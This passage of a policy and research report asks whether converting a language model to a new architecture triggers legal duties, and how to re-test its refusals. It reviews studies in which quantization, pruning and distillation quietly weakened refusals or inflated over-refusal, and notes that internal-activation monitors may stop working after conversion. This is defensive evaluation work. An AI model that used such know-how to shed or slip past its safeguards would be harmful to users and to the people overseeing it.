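| Goldstein and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7 billion | 18 trillion | 0.004% | 8,600 |
| Raje and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3 billion | 36 trillion | 0.008% | 4,000 |
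| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 20 billion | 15 trillion | 0.13% | 250 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Up to 150 billion | 36 trillion | 0.42% | 80 |

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula omits the compute used to run the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a teacher, but its guidelines do not specifically address the compute used to run one during distillation. Running a model takes about $2PD$ operations, a third of what training takes. In the conversion of Qwen2.5-72B, the teacher processed about 600 million tokens, and counting that compute raises the total from 0.004% to 0.005% of the original compute.

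Conversion takes more compute with a much larger teacher. Running a 70-billion-parameter teacher takes about three times as many operations as training an 8-billion-parameter student on the same text. Over 20 billion tokens, this would raise the share in the table for Llama-3-8B from 0.13% to about 0.5%, but one third is still more than 60 times larger.

The Commission also accepts a hardware-based estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of processors by the hours of use, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed achieved. AMD lists the peak speed of the processors that Goldstein and colleagues used as about $1.3\times10^{15}$ operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Assuming all eight ran at full speed for the whole 61 hours gives an upper limit of about $2.3\times10^{21}$ operations, or 0.03% of the original compute. This figure covers both teacher and student but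 excludes the short final stage on longer passages. It is less than a thousandth of the one-third threshold.

Failed experiments would not change the result either, because the Commission does not count research runs that produced only knowledge. If someone cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is fixed at a third of $10^{25}$ operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. The conversion of Qwen2.5-72B used about 1/110 of the lower limit.

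### What a converter would owe above the threshold

A developer who crosses the threshold would not necessarily have to test whether the converted model still refuses harmful requests. Safety evaluations are mandatory only for models with systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission requires someone who becomes a provider by modifying the model to document only the modification, and to cover only the new data in the copyright policy and training-data summary.

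The estimate above puts Qwen2.5-72B slightly below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the Commission allows a 30% margin of error in such estimates. The Commission can also designate a model below that level as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

Most of this compute would count toward the converted model's total. When developers start a model from existing weights, the Commission counts the training that produced those weights. It does not count the teacher's training when developers distill a model into a student with fresh weights. Conversion combines copied weights with distillation, and the guidelines do not discuss that combination. The most natural reading is that the original training counts, because the student contains weights from it. If an outsider converted a model with systemic risk and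 did enough training to become the provider of the result, the Commission would presume that the student posed systemic risk too.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025, including Qwen2.5, have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

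### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act applies a different test to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not plan for in that assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the system needs a new assessment.

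This test has no compute threshold, so a conversion that took three days could meet it. Suppose a recruitment company replaces the transformer in its ranking software with a converted version that processes long applications more cheaply. The software's purpose stays the same, but many converted models miss details in long documents. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, so if the conversion made the software less accurate, it could count as a substantial modification. The replacement would not count if the company had planned it and covered it in the first assessment.

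The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in other products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

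Conversion could also end an exemption for older systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a system's design changes significantly after the specified date, the system must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Replacing most of a model's attention layers changes its design, but regulators or courts would have to decide whether that is a significant change to the whole system.

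The Omnibus also added one rule that directly concerns refusals. Since December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and lack reasonable safeguards. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists refusal training among the possible safeguards. If converting an image-generating model stopped its refusals from working, the company might therefore need other safeguards before selling a system built on it, however little computation the conversion took. The ban mainly concerns images, video and audio, so it has little bearing on the text models in the conversion studies.

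### California's rule on substantially modified models

California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, has the wording that best fits a conversion. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law does not define "substantially modified", but replacing most of the attention layers and retraining the remaining weights would seem to qualify under any ordinary meaning.

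However, the law applies only to frontier models, which are those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including operations used for later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. Training Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the conversion studies discussed so far, took about a thirteenth of that, and converting it added very few operations.

The definition of a frontier developer also excludes most people who convert models, because it covers only those who have used, or intend to use, enough computation of their own to reach the threshold. If a company released the weights of a frontier model and a small laboratory converted it for a few thousand dollars, the laboratory would probably not have to produce a report. The company would have to produce one if it deployed its own conversion and the change counted as substantial.

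Even then, SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, which it defines in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing such risks. If a converted model started writing scam messages, that would not by itself pose a catastrophic risk, but if it started helping with biological weapons, that might.

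### New York's deleted clause on distillation

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, signed on December 19, 2025, explicitly covered some distilled models. A model could count as a frontier model if its developer had trained it by knowledge distillation from another frontier model. The distillation also had to cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

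The clause would not have covered conversions like those published so far. Goldstein and colleagues' largest conversion cost under $2,000, less than 1/2,500 of the limit, and its teacher was not a frontier model. The law also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, whereas a converted model is usually about the same size as its teacher. So a company could have spent millions of dollars converting a frontier model and still argued that the clause did not apply.

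An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 removed the clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the law now follows California's definition of a frontier model and defines the largest developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It will then cover a converted model only if the model meets the general threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, as in California.

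### Federal commitments

The United States government relies on voluntary commitments. Six large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems. These commitments mostly concern how a company supervises its work, and it is unclear from the descriptions whether modifying a model would require a new audit. A small laboratory that converts a Llama or Qwen model has not signed the Accord.

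The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of June 2, 2026. The framework was still confidential on September 9, when a coalition letter from ARI (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. At that point, outsiders could not check whether it covered modified models.

### What triggers new tests at the developers themselves?

The safety frameworks of the leading companies are relevant because only they can convert their closed models. Earlier versions tied new tests mainly to gains in capability:

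- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had improved as much as it would from four times the effective training compute, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.
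- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covered significant changes in how the company deployed a model, such as releasing its weights, if they made earlier safety reports no longer applicable.

Conversion aims to preserve abilities, so it would rarely have met a test based on capability gains. A student slightly less capable than its teacher would not have met such a test, even if it refused far less often. The companies revise their frameworks often, and the versions in force in December 2026 may have different triggers. California's SB 53 now requires the largest frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so their choice of triggers has legal consequences there.

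### What open-weight licenses require

Licenses apply to conversions of any size, but they mostly concern credit and commercial use. Goldstein and colleagues released their converted models under the Apache 2.0 license, and the 72-billion-parameter models are also subject to Alibaba's Qwen License Agreement. Apache 2.0 allows anyone to modify and redistribute a model if they include the license, keep existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. It does not require them to test the modified model or tell users how its behavior differs from the original's.

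Under the Qwen license for the 72-billion-parameter model, anyone who distributes a model built using it must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation. A company whose products have more than 100 million monthly users needs separate permission from Alibaba. In the EU, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, but the Commission does not consider a license open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users. A provider relying on the Qwen license therefore could not claim the exemption.

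Meta's Llama licenses are the most relevant to refusals. They require the names of derived models to begin with "Llama" and bind users to an acceptable use policy. The policy for Llama 3.2, which covers some of the models that Wang and colleagues converted, prohibits intentionally removing safety measures. Converting a model in order to disable its refusals would break that rule, but losing them by accident, by training on web pages without checking whether the model still refused, probably would not.

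## Should conversion require re-evaluation, and what should be tested?

Anyone who releases a converted model as a replacement for its teacher should check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Repeating every safety evaluation after every conversion would be hard to justify, but giving both models the same few hundred prompts takes little effort and would reveal a large drop in refusals. Research on other ways of making models more efficient supports running this check, because refusals often changed while general benchmark scores barely moved.

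### Why the teacher's results may not apply

A safety test samples a language model's behavior on a few hundred or thousand prompts. The student is a different model from the teacher and behaves like it mainly on text similar to what the student was trained on. If the teacher refused 98% of harmful requests, 98% is a reasonable but untested first guess for the student's refusal rate.

Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal a loss. Likelihood scoring missed most of the damage to QRWKV6-7B-Instruct's written answers, and safety seems even harder to infer from other scores. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared 17 compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship. Truthfulness followed performance much more closely, which is another reason not to treat TruthfulQA scores as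 evidence about refusals.

Conversion can also break safeguards that read a model's internal vectors. Bosco and Srinivasan found that a refusal direction works only if researchers measure it in the right component, which differs between transformers and recurrent models. A company that monitors the teacher's internal vectors for harmful requests would have to refit the monitor to the student and retest it.

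Testing takes little compute compared with conversion. Giving 1,000 prompts to both the original and converted models, with answers of 1,000 tokens each, produces 2 million tokens. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the test needs about a thousandth of the operations of a 700-million-token conversion. The practical difference is smaller, because generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does and someone also has to judge the answers. But a group that can convert a model almost certainly has the resources to run this test.

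### What happened after quantization and pruning

Researchers have tested models' refusals after quantization and pruning, and the results suggest what to expect from conversion. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy, for example, limits each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the space. Pruning removes weights or whole layers.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models. In ten versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers rose or stayed within about two points of the original's. The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B. The quality score was crude, based on similarity to reference texts, but developers often rely on this kind of check.

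Refusals can also increase. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B answered 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful continuations more often than the original when given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply (24.2%, up from 18.0%). Qwen3-4B showed no clear change in either test.

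Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in other patterns. Random changes raised or lowered refusals by several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real rounding errors tended to reverse their effect. Whether refusals rose or fell therefore depended on the particular errors, so Kaya recommends comparing every 4-bit copy with its original. If the errors left over from conversion behave similarly, one successful conversion is weak evidence that the next will succeed, even with the same recipe.

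This evidence contradicts the broader claim in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) that compression systematically weakens safeguards. The paper also predicts similar effects from other lossy changes, which would include conversion. Some loss after conversion is plausible, but the quantization results don't show that it is inevitable.

Pruning followed by retraining resembles conversion more closely, since engineers remove part of a trained network and then train the rest to imitate the original. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%.

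How often the pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused prompts after retraining depended on the retraining data. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a million tokens with no safety examples, the pruned version refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. When the retraining data included safety examples, it refused 59% of harmless prompts. These results support including refusals in the conversion data, but they also show that retraining can restore the original model's faults, such as refusing too many harmless prompts.

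Distillation on a much larger scale does not reliably restore safety either. Von Rad and colleagues tested a student with about 4 billion parameters that its developers derived from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 20 billion tokens, as many as some conversions use. It kept 92% of its teacher's knowledge score but only 72% of its safety score, the lowest of the 17 models. Two students that Nvidia made from Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% and 86% of their teacher's safety score. All three students are much smaller than their teachers, unlike most converted models. The safety score also covers over-refusal, so missing refusals may not explain all of the loss.

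Losses may also be sudden. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a vision-language model's refusals fell sharply once pruning had removed between 30% and 50% of its weights. A student that keeps half of its attention layers could therefore pass a safety test that one keeping a quarter fails.

### Objections to requiring a test

Copying most of the student's weights from the teacher does not guarantee that the student will refuse the same requests, because even small changes to weights can alter refusals. When Kaya applied only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the likelihood it gave to ordinary text hardly changed, but the share of jailbreak prompts it answered fell by 5.8 percentage points. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters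 compromised its safety. Those parameters had been chosen for their role in safety, and a conversion would be unlikely to alter exactly the same ones.

A requirement to test conversions might also spread to every fine-tuned or quantized model, unless the rule distinguishes between kinds of changes by their past test results. The European Commission had this concern about its own rules for modified models, and says it set a high compute threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without excessive burden. There is a good case for exempting 8-bit copies. None of those that Kaya compared with their originals had a significantly different rate of harmful answers after correction for multiple tests, and in Kadadekar's study no 8-bit copy changed refusals by more than 2.6 points. Results for 4-bit copies are mixed, and nobody has published such tests for conversions.

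Required re-evaluation would mainly burden small open-source groups. A full evaluation for biological or cyber risks would be a serious problem for them, but comparing refusals takes far fewer resources. Dhoka and colleagues ran most of their Llama and Qwen experiments on laptops. Repairs can also take little compute. *Q-realign* (2026) reports restoring the safety of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The larger burden is probably the human work of reading harmful answers to check the automatic judge. A public set of prompts and a shared judge would spare each group from building its own.

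A weaker student may be less dangerous than its teacher, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models makes some allowance for this. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a developer who has shown its strongest model to be safe has little extra to do for weaker models with similar safeguards. Converted models may not meet this condition, because refusal is one of the safeguards and nobody knows whether it survived the conversion.

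Compression also tends to weaken reasoning more than knowledge, which undercuts this argument. One model that Nvidia distilled from Llama kept 92% of its teacher's knowledge score but only 47% of its reasoning score. Such a model may be worse at planning an attack but still able to recite dangerous facts, and writing a scam message takes little reasoning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) shows that pruning can make safety-trained models less harmful and more likely to refuse, but that pruning targeted weights involved in harmful answers, which conversion does not do.

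Testing would do little to stop determined criminals because, as Kaya points out, someone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. It would mainly help companies that offer converted models in their products, and the people who use those products. The companies may assume that a converted model refuses whatever the teacher refused.

### What should trigger a test?

A rule could require a test when a modification uses a lot of compute, when it changes the architecture, or when the modified model's behavior differs measurably from the original's. The table applies these three triggers to a short conversion, a light fine-tune and a 4-bit copy.

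| Modification | Compute above a third of the original's | Changed architecture | Measured difference in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion of a 72-billion-parameter model on 700 million tokens | No, about 0.004% | Yes | Unknown |
| One pass over a set of math word problems | No | No | Yes in one experiment, where attack success rose from 2.6% to 14.2% |
| 4-bit copy | No, since it usually needs no training | No | Depends on the copy |

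Added compute is easy to calculate, but as a trigger for re-evaluation it misses all three cases, and it has little to do with refusals. Even in the EU, it is only a rule of thumb, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*.

A change of architecture is also easy to check, and it applies before a model's release. As a trigger for re-evaluation, it would cover the conversion but not the fine-tune, the only modification in the table with a known loss of safety. It would also need a precise definition. Replacing 27 of 36 attention layers clearly counts, but limiting one layer to the latest 4,000 tokens might not.

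Measured difference is the criterion closest to what matters, but using it means running a test to find out whether a test is necessary. A quick screening test can solve this. Kadadekar built one that compares how a modified model words its refusals with how the original did. Of 45 modified versions, it flagged all ten with hidden losses and cleared 23. But Kadadekar set the cutoff using these same versions and warns that other methods would need a new cutoff. In a converted model, new chat data could change the wording of refusals without making them rarer, so the screen might raise many false alarms.

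The Code of Practice already includes a version of this trigger. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the Code must have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find an evaluator. Comparing a converted model with its teacher could help prove this, but the converted model should also have to meet a minimum standard, because some teachers, such as Zephyr, rarely refuse anything.

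The most practical rule would combine two of the triggers and require a short comparison with the teacher after a change of architecture, and a fuller evaluation after a measured loss of safety. The short comparison also makes sense for 4-bit copies and fine-tunes, but they need a separate trigger because their architecture stays the same.

### What an adequate test would include

The teacher and student should receive the same prompts in the same chat format, with the same settings and enough tokens to finish their answers. Kaya limited answers to 128 tokens. The automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a human reader found it in 38.3%. They disagreed mostly about answers that the limit had cut off just as the model began to comply.

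An 8-bit copy of the teacher is a useful third model to test. In Kaya's study, 8-bit copies gave harmful answers at almost the same overall rate as the originals, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. If a student answers a few requests that its teacher refused, the difference may therefore be no more than this ordinary variation. The evaluation should check whether most of the changes go in the same direction.

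The harmful requests in the test set should include plain requests, jailbreaks, and prompts where the tester has already written the start of the model's reply. In Kaya's study, Qwen2.5-3B changed clearly only when the tester had started the reply, and Llama-3.2-3B only on jailbreaks, so either test alone would have missed one of the changes.

Tests should include harmless requests that sound alarming, because without them a bad repair can look excellent. XSTest, a common set of these, has 250 questions, such as how to kill a computer process. In *Safety for Whom?*, one round of refusal training cut unsafe answers from 26.3% to 0.14% but raised refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. Matched pairs, such as a request to write a phishing email and a request to explain how to spot one, are even more informative. Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests should also be reported separately. When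 Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned Qwen model without safety data, its average of correct refusals and correct answers was 72%, against 73% for the original, even though it had lost almost half its refusals.

Tests should include the same requests at the start of a conversation, after 10 and 50 turns, and after 32,000 tokens of unrelated text. If the student does worse than its teacher only in the long versions, the fixed-size memory is a likely cause. Other tests should put a rule in the system prompt, then ask for something that breaks it and separately ask what the rule was. If the student can't repeat the rule, its memory probably no longer holds it. If it can repeat the rule but still breaks it, the failure has a different cause.

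Using two judges of different kinds and having people read a sample of the answers would catch most judging errors. Bosco and Srinivasan had four language models judge the same answers, and the four agreed on only 72.8% of them. Dhoka and colleagues' keyword-matching program at first missed many of Llama's refusals because it looked only for straight apostrophes and Llama writes curly ones. Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 answers. It disagreed with the first on about a tenth of them, but all ten hidden losses remained.

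Safety tests should count garbled answers separately, because converted models sometimes fall into repetition and a judge can count a meaningless answer as either safe or harmful. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfill 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7% for the original. But 42% of the copy's answers were incoherent, compared with 3% of the original's. When asked for an insult, the copy repeated that it was not "insinuating" anyone. Older work on compressed models had a similar problem, and *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) warns that text quality distorts toxicity scores.

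Agnihotri and colleagues detected repetition by counting sequences of three consecutive words or tokens:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{unique}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

An answer counted as incoherent if $R$, the fraction of its sequences that repeat earlier ones, was above 0.3. For example, an answer with 100 sequences, of which only 60 are different, has an $R$ of 0.4 and fails. The measure misses fluent nonsense, so the judges should look for that too.

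Suppose a student gives harmful answers to 18 of 300 prompts and garbled answers to another 90. Its attack success rate is 6% over all prompts but 8.6% over the 210 coherent answers. The second figure is a better guide to what might happen if developers later fix the garbled output.

Testers should evaluate the student after distillation and again after any new post-training. If it refuses 50% of harmful requests in the first test and 95% in the second, the later training restored the refusals, and someone who repeats the conversion without that training should expect far fewer. The teacher should get the same new training, as in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' comparison.

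### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose a tester gives both models 300 harmful prompts. The teacher answers 6 of them and the student answers 18.

| | Student answers | Student refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher answers | 3 | 3 |
| Teacher refuses | 15 | 279 |

The two models behave differently on 18 prompts. The student alone answers 15 of these, and the teacher alone answers 3. If neither model were more inclined to answer than the other, each of the 18 would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

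$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{18}{0}+\binom{18}{1}+\binom{18}{2}+\binom{18}{3}}{2^{18}} = 2\times\frac{988}{262{,}144} \approx 0.008$$

The student's rate is 4 percentage points higher than the teacher's (95% confidence interval roughly 1.3 to 6.7 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Using the same prompts for both models makes the test more sensitive than treating the results as two unrelated samples, which would give a $p$ of about 0.02.

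A smaller test could easily miss this loss. With 100 prompts and the same rates, the teacher would answer 2 and the student 6. Of these, 5 might be answered only by the student and 1 only by the teacher. The exact test gives $p = 0.22$, and a careless evaluator might report that conversion had no significant effect on safety.

Testing under more conditions requires more prompts, because Holm's method, which Kaya used to limit false alarms, multiplies the smallest $p$ by the number of tests. With six tests, the adjusted $p$ for the result from 300 prompts would be 0.045, still below the usual limit of 0.05, but with seven it would exceed the limit.

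To show that a student is as safe as its teacher, the tester has to choose an acceptable margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference in safety lies inside it. Failing to find a difference is not enough. Kaya used a margin of 5 points in either direction with a 90% interval. In the example with 300 prompts, that interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points, so the student is measurably less safe and the loss could exceed the margin.

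A model that refuses all 300 harmful prompts in a test could still answer about 1% of harmful requests, or 10,000 in every million. A model with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of refusing all 300, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures. These need to be distinct requests that resemble what people really ask, because 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 requests would provide much less evidence.
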